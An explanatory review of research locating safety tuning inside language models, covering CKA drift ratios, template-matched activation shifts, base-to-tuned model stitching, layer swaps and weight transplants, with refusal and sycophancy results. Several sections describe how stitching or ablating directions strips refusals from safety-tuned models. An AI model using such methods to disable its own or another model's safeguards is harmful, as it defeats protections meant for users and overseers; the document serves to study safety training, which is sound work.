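Raw drift mixes safety with everything else that tuning changes. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, try to isolate the part that concerns safety with a ratio:

r = (1 − CKA on harmful prompts) / (1 − CKA on harmless prompts)

A ratio r above 1 means that activations changed more on harmful prompts than on ordinary instructions. At layer 23 of a 3-billion-parameter model, CKA was 0.819 on 300 harmful prompts and 0.920 on 300 ordinary instructions, so r is (1 − 0.819)/(1 − 0.920) = 0.181/0.080, or about 2.3.

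Zhu and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Instruct with the same model after further training on 10,000 harmless examples of reasoning about maths, code and other problems. The study calls Qwen2.5-Instruct the "base", but it had already received safety training. The further training raised the rate of harmful replies from 10.0% to 20.3% in the 3B model and from 13.3% to 25.3% in the 7B model. The ratio therefore shows where later training disturbed existing safety behaviour, which may not be where safety training first changed the model.

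In the 3B model, raw CKA similarity on harmful prompts fell to 0.46 at the last of 36 layers, but it fell almost as far on harmless prompts, so the ratio r was only 1.02 there. The ratio peaked earlier, at 1.45 to 2.27 in layers 20 to 26. Some early layers also had ratios above 2, but both distances were tiny there, so Zhu and colleagues treat those ratios as noise. In the 7B model, the ratio was 1.25 to 1.50 in layers 15 to 19 and below 1 from layer 21 onwards.

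A high ratio could also arise because the harmful prompts resemble one another more than the ordinary instructions do. Their activations would then be less spread out, so the same disturbance would lower their CKA more. Repeating the test with a narrow set of harmless prompts, such as requests for recipes, would show how much this matters. The ratio also leaves out any shift common to all the harmful prompts, which Zhu and colleagues measured separately, along a direction that distinguishes refusing from complying. In the 7B model's peak layers, activations had moved away from refusal.

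They then tested the chosen layers by penalising movement along this direction during the reasoning training. In the 7B model, penalising layers 15 to 19 reduced harmful replies to 11.3%. Extending the penalty to layer 23, where the ratio was below 1, gave a worse rate of 19.3%. In the 3B model, penalising the peak layers left the rate at 18.7%, and only a wider range, layers 19 to 32, restored it to 10.0%. The ratio was a useful first guess about where to intervene, but layers outside its peak also mattered. The evidence comes from just two models, because the same reasoning data did not produce this combination of lost safety and preserved reasoning in the Gemma, Ministral and larger Qwen models tested.

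### How chat templates can distort the comparison

Researchers usually run a tuned model with its chat template and a base model on plain text, so the activations differ partly because the inputs do. If they record activations at the last token, they may be comparing a template marker in one model with the last word of the request in the other. Centring would remove the template's effect from CKA only if the template shifted every prompt's activation by the same amount.

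Nakamura (2026), in *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, separates formatting from tuning by running both models on both kinds of input. With h for the activation at a given layer, the comparisons are:

- Naive shift = h_tuned(template) − h_base(plain text)
- Template-matched shift = h_tuned(template) − h_base(template)
- Formatting shift = h_tuned(template) − h_tuned(plain text)
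- Difference-in-differences = template-matched shift on a harmful prompt − average template-matched shift on harmless prompts

Suppose tuning moves harmful prompts by 5 along some direction and harmless prompts by 4, with matched templates. The difference-in-differences is 5 − 4 = 1. The subtraction removes whatever tuning did to both kinds of prompt, such as teaching the model to respond to the template.

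Nakamura applied this to three pairs of models, using 200 harmful requests and 200 harmless factual queries. Nakamura measured how many directions were needed to account for 95% of the shift's squared size, and how closely the shift's largest direction matched the refusal direction, which Nakamura defines as the difference between the tuned model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. A match of 1 means the two directions are parallel, and 0 means they are unrelated.

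| Model | Directions needed: naive | Directions needed: matched | Match with refusal direction: naive | Match: matched | Match: difference-in-differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46 | 12 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.77 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 34 | 17 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34 | 16 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.50 |

Using the same template for both models reduced the number of directions by a factor of 2.0 to 3.9, so comparing them with different templates makes tuning look more complex than it is. But using the same template hardly improved the match with the refusal direction. The largest part of the remaining shift was common to harmful and harmless prompts, and only the difference-in-differences removed it.

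Some of that improvement follows from the arithmetic. Averaged over the harmful prompts, the difference-in-differences equals

(tuned model's harmful average − its harmless average) − (base model's harmful average − its harmless average)

The first bracket is the refusal direction itself, but the result is still informative because the two brackets would cancel if the base model already separated the prompts in the same way and to the same extent. The strong matches for Llama and Gemma so suggest that tuning added to this separation. Qwen's weaker match might mean that its base model already separated the prompts more. That would fit the 40% refusal rate that Sharma and Trivedi measured, but Nakamura did not test this explanation.

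The correction also depends on the choice of harmless prompts. Nakamura's harmful prompts ask for help with an action, while the harmless ones ask for facts, so some of the remaining difference could come from the type of request. Harmless requests for help would be a closer control.

To check whether the measured shifts affect behaviour, Nakamura removed the three largest directions of the template-matched shift from a band of middle layers. Refusals of harmful prompts fell from 99% to 0% in Gemma, from 96% to 54% in Qwen and from 97% to 80% in Llama. When three random directions were removed instead, all three models still refused at least 94% of the time. In Llama, refusals were at 99% after removing only the second-largest direction, so the size of a change does not reliably predict its effect on refusal, even when the templates match.

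## Running a safety-tuned model on its base model's activations

Stitching directly tests whether one model can use another's activations, which a similarity score does not show. It feeds the output of one network's early layers into the later layers of another and checks how well the hybrid performs.

### Stitching with a trained connector

*Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (Lenc and Vedaldi, 2014) introduced the method for image classifiers. Lenc and Vedaldi replaced the first layers of AlexNet with layers from a separately trained network. When they passed the activations across unchanged, the hybrid got more than 99% of images wrong, because the two networks used different coordinates. They then trained a linear map, called a stitching layer, to translate between the two halves. With one layer from another network trained on the same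 images, the hybrid's error rate was 43%, the same as AlexNet's own. With five layers from a network trained to recognise places, the error rate was 65%.

Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, turned this into a measure. Let B≤ℓ be the first ℓ layers of network B, A>ℓ the remaining layers of network A, and s the connector. Then

stitching penalty = minₛ error of A>ℓ(s(B≤ℓ(x))) − error of A(x)

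The penalty is the accuracy lost by swapping the layers, so it has a practical meaning that a CKA score lacks. A penalty near zero means that A works about as well on B's activations as on its own. For image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights, the penalty was at most about 3 percentage points. The penalty can also differ by direction, because A may be able to use B's activations even if B cannot use A's.

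A trained connector might create the match it is supposed to detect. To guard against this, Bansal and colleagues kept their connectors simple and checked that layers from an untrained network still gave a high penalty. Later work found that these precautions were not enough. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, reached high accuracy by stitching layers that were far apart in their networks and should have had different functions. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, stitched networks to themselves and tested whether each layer's best match was itself, as it should be. Connectors trained for accuracy identified the correct layer 64% of the time in one type of network and 24% in another, whereas CKA was right every time. Balogh and Jelasity found that such connectors can produce activations that are unlike any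 the later layers normally receive but still lead to the right output.

A different kind of connector, trained only to reproduce the activations the receiving network would have computed itself, passed the same test. *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to connect language models of different sizes. A hybrid of GPT-2 small's early layers and GPT-2 medium's later layers had a loss of 3.08, compared with 3.07 for the small model alone and 2.77 for the medium model alone. The later layers could use the small model's activations but could not recover what the small model had not computed.

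In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) trained a network to tell ten plain colours apart, then stitched it into a network that had only learned to read grey handwritten digits. After they trained a connector on the colour images, the hybrid classified the colours with 100% accuracy, compared with the digit network's 99.0% on digits. Random noise arranged in ten clusters worked too. The connector only had to send each cluster to a region that the digit network associated with one of its ten classes, so stitching could succeed without the two networks having any information in common.

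Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, propose a stricter test. They generate artificial inputs that the first network represents almost exactly like real ones, and train the connector on those. If the second network relies on details that the first ignores, it responds to the artificial inputs differently from real ones, and the connector works poorly on real data.

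### Stitching two checkpoints without a connector

A base model and its tuned copy share a starting point, so it is possible to leave the connector out. Sharma and Trivedi do this with a method they call cross-checkpoint activation stitching. The donor and the receiver read the same tokens. At a chosen layer l, the researchers overwrite the receiver's residual stream with the donor's, and the receiver's remaining layers pick the next token. They repeat this at every position in the prompt and for every token of the reply. For a model with L layers, the result is equivalent to a hybrid:

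donor's layers 1 to l → receiver's layers l + 1 to L → receiver's output matrix

In a forward stitch, the base model is the donor and the tuned model is the receiver. A layer sweep moves the stitch through the network one or two layers at a time to show how the hybrid's behaviour depends on how many layers come from the base model.

Sharma and Trivedi say that a tuned model has "representational inertia" at layer l, for a given set of prompts, if a forward stitch there makes it behave like its base model:

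stitched_l(x) ≈ base(x) for every prompt x in the set

The sign ≈ means the two models agree on the behaviour the researchers are measuring, such as the refusal rate, even if they produce different words. The definition applies to one layer and one set of prompts at a time, so a model can show inertia at layer 20 and not at layer 5.

This method trains no connector that could create the match, but the other limits of stitching still apply. Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, notes that a stitch works in only one direction and that a successful stitch does not show that two networks perform a task in the same way. Fluent text from the hybrid is still evidence of compatibility, because tuning did not train the later layers to process the base model's activations.

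### Refusal as the stitch moves deeper

Sharma and Trivedi tested six pairs of models on the 100 harmful prompts in JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. Both models in a pair received the prompt in the tuned model's chat template, which avoids the formatting mismatch that Nakamura found in other comparisons. Claude Sonnet 5 labelled each reply as a refusal, as compliance or as degenerate (empty, repetitive, incoherent or otherwise not a real attempt to respond). The refusal rate is the share of non-degenerate replies that were refusals. In a check, a second language model agreed with Claude on 93% of the 75 replies that both labelled.

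With 100 prompts, each rate is uncertain by up to 10 percentage points either way. The judge counted even a partial attempt at a request as compliance, and the sample replies were only 40 tokens long. The experiment therefore measures whether a model begins to comply, but gives little indication of how much its full answer would help someone with bad intentions.

In all six pairs, the refusal rate fell as the stitch moved deeper. The flip depth is the depth at which the rate was halfway between the tuned model's and the base model's. The table gives the reported depths and the corresponding layers, worked out from each model's size.

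| Tuned model | Flip depth | Layer | Tuned layers still running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 31% | 10 of 32 | 22 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 31% | 10 of 32 | 22 |
| OLMo-2-13B-Instruct | 35% | 14 of 40 | 26 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 58% | 28 of 48 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 75% | 21 of 28 | 7 |
| Tülu-3-8B-SFT | 88% | 28 of 32 | 4 |

A flip does not always mean that the model complies with most requests. Refusals fell almost to zero in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, but only by about half in OLMo-2-13B, Qwen2.5-7B and Tülu. They fell least in Qwen2.5-14B, whose base model already refuses many of the prompts. A Qwen2.5-7B hybrid with 26 of its 28 layers from the base model still refused 58% of the time.

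The Llama-2-7B result is weaker than it looks, because the hybrid often stopped producing sensible text. Across the layers tested, 52% of its replies were degenerate, compared with at most 10% for each of the other five pairs. At layer 10, its flip layer, 28 of 100 replies were refusals, 34 complied and 38 were degenerate. The refusal rate is then

28 / (28 + 34) = 45%

Without a stitch, the model refused 97 times and complied 3 times. With the stitch, refusals fell by 69 but compliance rose by only 31, because the other 38 replies were degenerate and no longer real answers. Such replies seem to become more common at deeper layers. At layer 15, refusals made up 12% of the usable replies in one of the paper's experiments and 3% of all replies in another. If the two runs were comparable, about three-quarters of the replies at that layer were degenerate.

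Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-13B provide better evidence for an early and fluent reversal. Both flipped about a third of the way through the network with few degenerate replies, so more than 20 tuned layers could process the base model's activations and produce coherent text without restoring the refusals. However, the Mistral pair combines a base model from release 0.1 with a tuned model from release 0.2, so part of the difference between them may not come from tuning.

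### Other explanations for the reversal

Overwriting a model's activations is drastic, and many disturbances might stop it from refusing, so Sharma and Trivedi tried several alternatives to the base model's activations. They did this in three of the pairs, but not in Mistral-7B or OLMo-2-13B. Each cell below gives the percentages of refusals, compliant replies and degenerate replies.

| Change to the activations | Llama-2-7B, layer 10 | Qwen2.5-7B, layer 24 | Tülu-3-8B-SFT, layer 21 |
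|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97 / 3 / 0 | 93 / 4 / 3 | 100 / 0 / 0 |
| Base activations for the same prompt | 28 / 34 / 38 | 56 / 41 / 3 | 61 / 18 / 17 |
| Random noise as large as the difference between the models | 98 / 1 / 1 | 93 / 6 / 1 | 100 / 0 / 0 |
| The difference between the models, randomly rotated | 96 / 0 / 4 | 93 / 4 / 3 | 100 / 0 / 0 |
| Base activations for unrelated text | 0 / 0 / 97 | 0 / 0 / 96 | 0 / 0 / 95 |
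| Base activations from two layers earlier | 43 / 25 / 32 | 70 / 20 / 10 | 81 / 9 / 9 |
| Base activations from four layers later | 10 / 11 / 79 | 9 / 5 / 86 | 49 / 31 / 16 |

Noise and random rotation barely changed refusals, so the size of the disturbance does not explain the reversal. Activations from unrelated text produced gibberish, even when they came from the tuned model itself. The reversal therefore depends on the base model having processed the same prompt. The result is clearest in Qwen2.5-7B, where refusals fell by 37 percentage points, compliance rose by the same amount, and the share of degenerate replies did not change.

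The rows for neighbouring layers are a version of the test that trained connectors failed. Base activations from two layers earlier still removed some refusals, so the match between corresponding layers is only approximate. But activations from four layers later mostly destroyed the text in Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. In those two models, at least, stitching without a connector works only between layers that are close together. The same mismatch did much less damage in Tülu.

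A fixed shift between the base and tuned models' activations does not by itself explain why stitching reduces refusal. Sharma and Trivedi added the average difference between the two models' activations to the tuned model's activations instead of stitching, and Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B both still refused 94% of the prompts. Under a full stitch in the same experiment, they refused 30% and 57% respectively. The part of the difference that varies between prompts and tokens must therefore matter.

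The shared part of the difference between the two models' activations is large. A quarter of the way through Llama-2-7B, the difference was about as long as the activations, and three-quarters of the way through it was 1.56 times as long. It pointed in nearly the same direction for every prompt, with an average cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.91, where 1 would mean identical directions. CKA removes any shift that all prompts share, which helps explain why Jeong and colleagues measured an average score of 0.991 for the same pair. In the stitching experiment, the shared shift was not enough to reverse refusal, so a measure that ignores it does not necessarily miss the main cause of refusal.

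Sharma and Trivedi also blended the two models' activations instead of replacing one with the other:

h = (1 − λ) h_tuned + λ h_base

Refusals did not change up to λ = 0.5, then fell steadily between λ = 0.75 and the full stitch at λ = 1. One simple explanation is a threshold. For example, if a harmful prompt produces a refusal signal of 4 in the tuned activations and 0 in the base activations, and the later layers refuse whenever the signal is above 1, then an even blend has a signal of 2 and the model still refuses. It stops refusing only at λ = 0.75, where the signal reaches 1. The result is consistent with a threshold but does not establish one. It does show that these models keep refusing when half the difference between their activations and the base model's is removed.

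### How closely the hybrid follows the base model

Two models can refuse equally often and still write quite different replies, so Sharma and Trivedi asked a language model whether each of the hybrid's replies was closer to the base model's reply, the tuned model's, or neither. They also measured the KL divergence between the hybrid's next-token probabilities and those of each original model, along the hybrid's own replies. The third column of the table shows how often the hybrid's stance was closer to the base model's.

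| Pair and layer | Refusal rate | Stance closer to base | KL to base | KL to tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, layer 8 | 76% | 27% | 1.35 | 0.40 |
| Llama-2-7B, layer 10 | 45% | 45% | 1.03 | 0.62 |
| Llama-2-7B, layer 15 | 12% | 100% | 0.67 | 1.10 |
| Llama-2-7B, layer 30 | 0% | 75% | 0.16 | 2.12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, layer 13 | 94% | 4% | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, layer 21 | 65% | 43% | 0.12 | 0.72 |
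| Qwen2.5-7B, layer 26 | 58% | 40% | 0.04 | 0.77 |
| Tülu-3-8B-SFT, layer 15 | 89% | 14% | 0.43 | 1.01 |
| Tülu-3-8B-SFT, layer 28 | 68% | 43% | 0.04 | 1.35 |

By the last few layers, the hybrids based on Qwen2.5-7B and Tülu predict almost the same tokens as their base models, with a KL divergence of 0.04. Yet the judge found their stance closer to the base model's less than half the time. Sharma and Trivedi take this to mean that the behaviour reverts while the style may still differ. A simpler explanation for much of this may be that Qwen's base model refuses many of these prompts too, and when both original models refuse, the judge has little to tell apart.

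The hybrids' predictions became more like the base model's well before their refusal rates did. From layer 10 onwards, the Tülu hybrid had a lower KL divergence to the base model than to the tuned model, but at layer 15 it still refused 89% of the prompts. This is partly because the researchers measured KL on the hybrid's own replies, which at that depth were mostly refusals. Experiments by Qi and colleagues and by Lyu and colleagues showed that a base model can continue a refusal fairly well once it has begun. KL over the whole reply can therefore be low even when the hybrid and the base model differ greatly in how they start it.

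The effect also depends on how long the stitch lasts. In a separate experiment, Sharma and Trivedi replaced activations only at the prompt's positions and let the tuned model process its reply with its own layers. Llama-2-7B then refused at every depth, whereas from layer 15 the full stitch had cut refusals to 3% of replies. Qwen2.5-7B and Tülu responded similarly to both versions until about halfway through the network. Beyond that, the prompt-only stitch had a weaker effect; at layer 28, for example, Tülu refused 72% of the time with the prompt-only stitch and 34% with the full one.

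This difference is also evidence about how many tokens of the reply safety tuning affects. A model predicts the first token of its reply from the last position of the prompt. Both versions of the stitch overwrite that position, and the models always chose the most likely token, so the first token should be the same in both. Llama-2-7B's persistent refusals must therefore depend on what happens after the first token, once the model is using its own early layers again. In a later test with a stitch at layer 19, the same model refused 85% of 312 harmful prompts when the stitch covered the prompt and the first ten tokens of the reply, but only 2% when it covered the whole reply. Some of that drop is probably due to degenerate text, which this pair produces more often than the others. Even so, the tuned model could usually return to refusing after ten tokens under the base model's influence, which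 does not fit the extreme view that tuning changes only the opening of the reply.

In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked base and tuned models whether German texts had a human or an AI author. Tuning made the models' answers worse on average. In two models with checkpoints from each stage of training, connector-free stitching traced this change to weights in the early layers. But when Laubrock exchanged activations at selected positions from the middle layers onwards, the change moved with the positions after the text, such as those of the question, rather than with the text itself. A change that begins in the early layers can therefore take effect mainly through the tokens that follow the material being judged. Experiments that replace activations at every position at once, such as the refusal experiment, cannot show this.

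### Interpreting a flip depth

Before a layer sweep replaces any layers, the hybrid is the tuned model. After the last layer is replaced, it is the base model except for the final rescaling and the output matrix. Athanasiadis and colleagues likewise treat the two ends of a stitching plot as the two original models. The refusal rate therefore has to move from the tuned model's level to roughly the base model's level during the sweep. This would happen even if safety tuning had rebuilt every layer, so a reversal on its own is not evidence that the tuning was shallow. The informative results are how early the reversal comes and whether the text stays fluent.

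Given the base model's last-layer activations, the tuned model is only roughly guaranteed to behave like the base model, because it still uses its own output matrix. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* showed that a specially trained output matrix can make a base model refuse, and in some of Sharma and Trivedi's own fine-tuned models, refusals did not fall halfway at any layer. But in the released versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Tülu, the KL divergence of 0.04 near the last layer suggests that the tuned output matrix makes little difference.

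Sharma and Trivedi present the reversal as a vulnerability in safety-tuned models. Its practical importance seems limited, because anyone who can stitch the models already has the base model and could use it instead. What the hybrid appears to recover may also come from the donor. When Sharma and Trivedi stitched models that had been trained to forget a subject, the hybrids' answers followed the version of the question the donor had seen. For refusal, the experiment is more useful for studying what tuning changed.

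The exact depths are quite uncertain. The Llama-2-7B pair flips at layer 10 throughout the paper, but for the other two pairs that appear in several experiments, the flip layer varies from one experiment to another.

| Experiment | Qwen2.5-7B (28 layers) | Tülu-3-8B-SFT (32 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Main sweep | 21 | 28 |
| Noise and other controls | 24 | 21 |
| Stitching in both directions | 17 | 22 |

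Refusal rates in these pairs decline gradually, so the halfway point is easy to misplace when each rate is uncertain by up to 10 points. The main sweep also tested only every other layer. The counting method matters too, since Tülu's refusal rate at layer 28 is 68% in the comparison of outputs but 34% in the prompt-only experiment, which includes degenerate replies in the total. The data therefore don't show whether Tülu flips later than Qwen2.5-7B, but Llama-2-7B flips earlier than both in every version.

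Layers before the flip support a firmer conclusion. Qwen2.5-7B still refused 94% of the prompts when the base model supplied its first 13 layers, so the changes tuning made to those layers were unnecessary for refusing these requests. The base model's activations contained enough information for the remaining 15 tuned layers to identify which requests to refuse. By the same reasoning, a late flip means that the last part of the network can produce refusals largely on its own. Such a model is "deep" in that the stitch has to come late to stop refusals, but it is just as reasonable to call it shallow, because the changes needed for refusal are close to the output.

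An early flip is harder to interpret, because tuning may have changed the later layers as well. Suppose that the early layers write a warning signal of strength a, the later layers multiply it by b, and the model refuses when a × b is greater than 3. In the base model, a and b are both 1, so it does not refuse. Tuning could produce refusals in either of these ways:

| What tuning changes | Tuned model | Forward stitch | Reverse stitch |
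|---|---|---|---|
| Early layers only (a = 4, b = 1) | 4 × 1 = 4, refuses | 1 × 1 = 1, complies | 4 × 1 = 4, refuses |
| Both halves (a = 2, b = 2) | 2 × 2 = 4, refuses | 1 × 2 = 2, complies | 2 × 1 = 2, complies |

The forward stitch removes refusal in both cases, even though half of the change in the second case is in the later layers. The two cases can be distinguished only with the reverse stitch, which runs the tuned layers first and then the base layers.

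## Moving safety-tuned layers into the base model

A forward stitch tests whether a behaviour can be removed, and a reverse stitch tests whether it can be installed. The two tests can locate the behaviour in different parts of the network.

### Why removal and installation can disagree

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish two kinds of experiment that copy activations from one run of a model into another. Breaking part of a working run shows whether that part is necessary for a behaviour, while repairing part of a failing run shows whether that part is sufficient to restore it. Neither result implies the other. If two components must both work, breaking either one stops the behaviour, but repairing only one does not restore it. If either component is enough, repairing one restores the behaviour, but breaking only one does not stop it.

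The same reasoning applies to tuned and base layers. Suppose that tuning taught a model to refuse by changing layer 10, or layers 10 and 20:

| What tuning changed | Forward stitch stops refusals at | Reverse stitch starts refusals at |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 10 only | Layer 10 | Layer 10 |
| Layers 10 and 20, both needed | Layer 10 | Layer 20 |
| Layers 10 and 20, either enough | Layer 20 | Layer 10 |

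To show that safety behavior is located in particular layers, researchers need to test both whether moving those layers into the base model installs the behavior and whether replacing them with base layers in the tuned model removes it. If installing the behavior takes more tuned layers than removing it, several changes probably have to work together, whereas some of the changes are probably redundant if it takes fewer.

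Sharma and Trivedi studied a model in which the location of the change was known. The unlearning method RMU had made the model forget hazardous biology by changing only layers 6 to 8. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell from 65% to 30%, where guessing gives 25%. Restoring the original version of one of these layers brought accuracy back to 63%, 62% or 47%, depending on the layer. But moving one edited layer into the original model left accuracy at 64 to 66%, and accuracy fell to 30% only when all three were moved. Someone who only restored layer 6 might have concluded that the whole change was in that layer.

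### Reverse stitches

Sharma and Trivedi tested stitching in both directions. In Qwen2.5-7B and Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the reverse stitch already refused as often as the tuned model at the forward flip layer, which was layer 17 in Qwen and layer 22 in Tülu. They conclude that refusal behaves as if it were localised in these two models. They consider this only approximately true of Llama-2-7B, because the forward flip came at layer 10 but the reverse stitch reached 90% of the tuned refusal rate at layer 14.

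The result was different for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever view a user expresses. The forward stitch reversed the tuned behaviour within the first quarter of the layers in Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Tülu. The reverse stitch matched the tuned model only in Mistral-7B, and not until layer 23 of 32. Base activations can therefore undo this training early in the network, but installing it takes most of the tuned layers, and even those may not be enough.

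The results for Qwen2.5-7B and Tülu are weaker evidence than they seem about where tuning changed the model. Suppose that tuning changed all 28 layers of a model equally, so that each tuned layer adds 1 to a refusal signal, and the model refuses when the total is above 10. A forward stitch would stop refusals at layer 18, when only ten tuned layers are left, and a reverse stitch would start them at layer 11. The reverse-stitched model would therefore already refuse at layer 18, as it did at the flip layers of Qwen2.5-7B and Tülu, even though the change is spread evenly over the network. To rule out an even spread, researchers would need to know where the reverse stitch first produces refusals, or to test the middle layers separately.

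Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment is Localized*, also copied activations in both directions between the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B, using 80 pairs of human-preferred and rejected replies. Copying one layer's activations from the tuned model into the base model made the preferred replies more likely relative to the rejected ones, especially around the middle layers. Copying in the other direction changed little. Chaudhury concludes that alignment is concentrated in a mid-layer bottleneck. But the effect peaks at layer 8, and activations copied from there also reflect every tuned layer before it, so the peak does not show that tuning changed layer 8 itself. The small effect of late layers is also puzzling, because replacing all the activations near the output should make the receiving model behave nearly like the one they came from.

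### Swapping layers in the middle

Sharma and Trivedi also replaced a run of consecutive layers with base layers, leaving tuned layers on both sides. In Llama-2-7B, swapping one, two or four layers left the refusal rate at 94 to 99% wherever the run began. Swapping eight lowered the rate much further in some positions, to 33% for layers 3 to 10, 36% for layers 4 to 11 and 57% for layers 9 to 16. The rate was 97% for eight-layer runs that started at layer 14 or later.

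Swapping in up to eight consecutive base layers never removed refusal in the other two models. The lowest refusal rates were 88% in Qwen2.5-7B and 72% in Tülu, compared with 94% and 100% without a swap. If a few neighbouring layers had held all the changes needed for refusal, one of these swaps should have removed it. In the example above, by contrast, swapping eight layers leaves a signal of 20, well over the threshold.

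Tuning also seems to have given Qwen2.5-7B more than one set of changes sufficient for refusal. In the stitched models, its last 15 tuned layers were enough for 94% refusal when the base model supplied the first 13, and its first 17 tuned layers were enough when the base model supplied the rest. Only layers 14 to 17 belong to both sets, and the model can still refuse after an eight-layer swap that includes all four.

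Llama-2-7B, which Sharma and Trivedi call only approximately localised, has the better evidence for a location. The forward stitch, the reverse stitch and the swaps all point to changes between about layers 3 and 14. No four-layer swap had much effect, so the changes are spread over that range. But this is also the pair whose forward stitches often produced degenerate text, so some of the lost refusals may reflect damage to the model.

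### Transplanting selected weights

In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) separated the attention and MLP blocks within a layer, which stitching cannot do, by copying selected weights from a tuned model into an untuned one. This transplant fully replaces the selected weights and leaves the rest unchanged, whereas a blend moves every weight part of the way toward its tuned value.

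The experiments used two pairs of models. The first pair is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 28-layer reasoning model, and RealSafe-R1-7B, a version of it trained on about 10,000 harmful requests and 5,000 jailbreak prompts. The second pair is Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, and saferlhf_ultra_sft, a safety-tuned model from the same family.

For each pair, Zong and colleagues took up to 30 harmful prompts from each of three benchmarks, keeping only prompts that the tuned model refused and the untuned model answered. For the first pair, they then built a larger test of another 100 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones, with similar filtering. The table shows total refusals across the three benchmarks and lists the larger test's results separately.

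| Tuned weights in the untuned model | Pair 1, of 90 harmful | Pair 2, of 90 harmful | Pair 1, of 100 new harmful | Pair 1, of 100 harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All attention weights | 17 | 5 | 8 | 2 |
| All MLP weights | 63 | 42 | 61 | 33 |
| First half of the layers | 29 | 30 | 24 | 4 |
| Second half of the layers | 38 | 2 | 44 | 7 |
| First five layers | 6 | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| Middle five layers | 21 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
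| Last five layers | 13 | 0 | 8 | 0 |

Transplanting MLP weights increased refusals more than transplanting attention weights in both pairs, by a factor of at least 2.7 on every benchmark where the attention weights had any effect. But MLP blocks also hold more weights, about seven times as many as attention blocks in the first pair and about four times as many in the second. In the larger test, refusals differed by a factor of 7.6, so the MLP advantage per weight was small. A fairer comparison would transplant equal numbers of weights.

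The hybrid with tuned MLP weights and untuned attention weights also shows the effect of removing the attention changes. It refused 61 of the 100 prompts, while the tuned model refused all 100 when Zong and colleagues selected them, so restoring the untuned attention weights eliminated about 39 refusals. Tuned attention weights alone produced only 8 refusals, so the attention changes matter more than that result alone suggests. Since 61 and 8 add up to 69, at least 31 of the prompts drew a refusal only when both kinds of weight were tuned, apart from any effect of the embeddings and output matrix.

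*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) argues that safety depends too heavily on a few attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention block. This is compatible with the transplant results because a head could be essential to refusal and still have come from pretraining almost unchanged. Disabling a head shows whether the tuned model uses it, whereas replacing it with the base version shows whether it needed tuning.

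An earlier test copied activations instead of weights. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, trained three models to follow instructions and then to be safe. They ranked the units inside the MLP blocks by how much their activations changed in the second stage. Copying the activations of the top 20,000 units, about 3 to 6% of the total, from the safety-tuned model into the instruction-tuned model at each step of its reply recovered over 90% of the safety gain, while copying those of random units had no effect. The training had adjusted only MLP blocks, so this does not show that MLPs matter more than attention. The copied activations also carry the results of earlier tuned layers, which a model with transplanted weights would have to compute itself.

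### The middle layers

Zong and colleagues next divided the MLP weights into groups of four layers. They started with the untuned model and repeatedly added whichever tuned group raised refusals most. In all six searches, one for each combination of model pair and benchmark, the first group added was layers 8 to 11. They count layers from 0, so these are layers 9 to 12 in the numbering used for the stitches.

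The agreement is striking, but the margins were tiny:

| Refusals out of 30 with one tuned MLP group | Layers 9 to 12 | Best other group |
|---|---|---|
| Pair 1, TwinPrompt | 7 | 6 |
| Pair 1, SGXSTest | 3 | 3 |
| Pair 1, AdvBench | 10 | 9 |
| Pair 2, TwinPrompt | 2 | 1 |
| Pair 2, SGXSTest | 0 | 0 |
| Pair 2, AdvBench | 1 | 0 |

The search broke ties between groups by choosing the one that produced more safe answers that were not refusals. On the 100 new prompts, layers 9 to 12 produced 13 refusals and the next best group, layers 21 to 24, produced 11. Layers 9 to 12 may well be the most effective single group, but most of the effect of the MLP weights came from other layers.

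The replies also varied by chance, because the models sampled their words with some randomness. Zong and colleagues tested the three search orders from the first pair on 30 harmless prompts from OR-Bench. All three orders produce the same final hybrid once all seven groups are in place, yet it wrongly refused 3, 3 and 6 of the prompts. A difference of one prompt in 30 is therefore weak evidence on its own.

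### Combinations and over-refusal

The effects of the layer groups were not additive, and a group that produced no refusals alone could still raise the total when combined with others. In the larger test, layers 9 to 12 alone gave 13 refusals and layers 17 to 20 alone gave at most 7, but the two groups together gave 29. In the second pair, layers 21 to 24 alone produced no refusals on TwinPrompt, but adding them last raised the total from 12 to 21.

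In five of the six searches, adding a tuned group sometimes reduced refusals. In the larger test, refusals rose from 13 with one tuned group to 64 with six, then fell to 61 with all seven. Zong and colleagues take these drops as evidence that some tuned groups interfere with others. The search method may explain part of them. At each step before the last, the search picks the highest of several noisy counts, which will tend to be too high by chance. At the last step, only one group is left, so there is nothing to choose between. A small final drop could therefore appear without any interference. Some drops were larger, such as from 24 to 19 out of 30 in the first pair on TwinPrompt, and repeated runs would show whether they are real.

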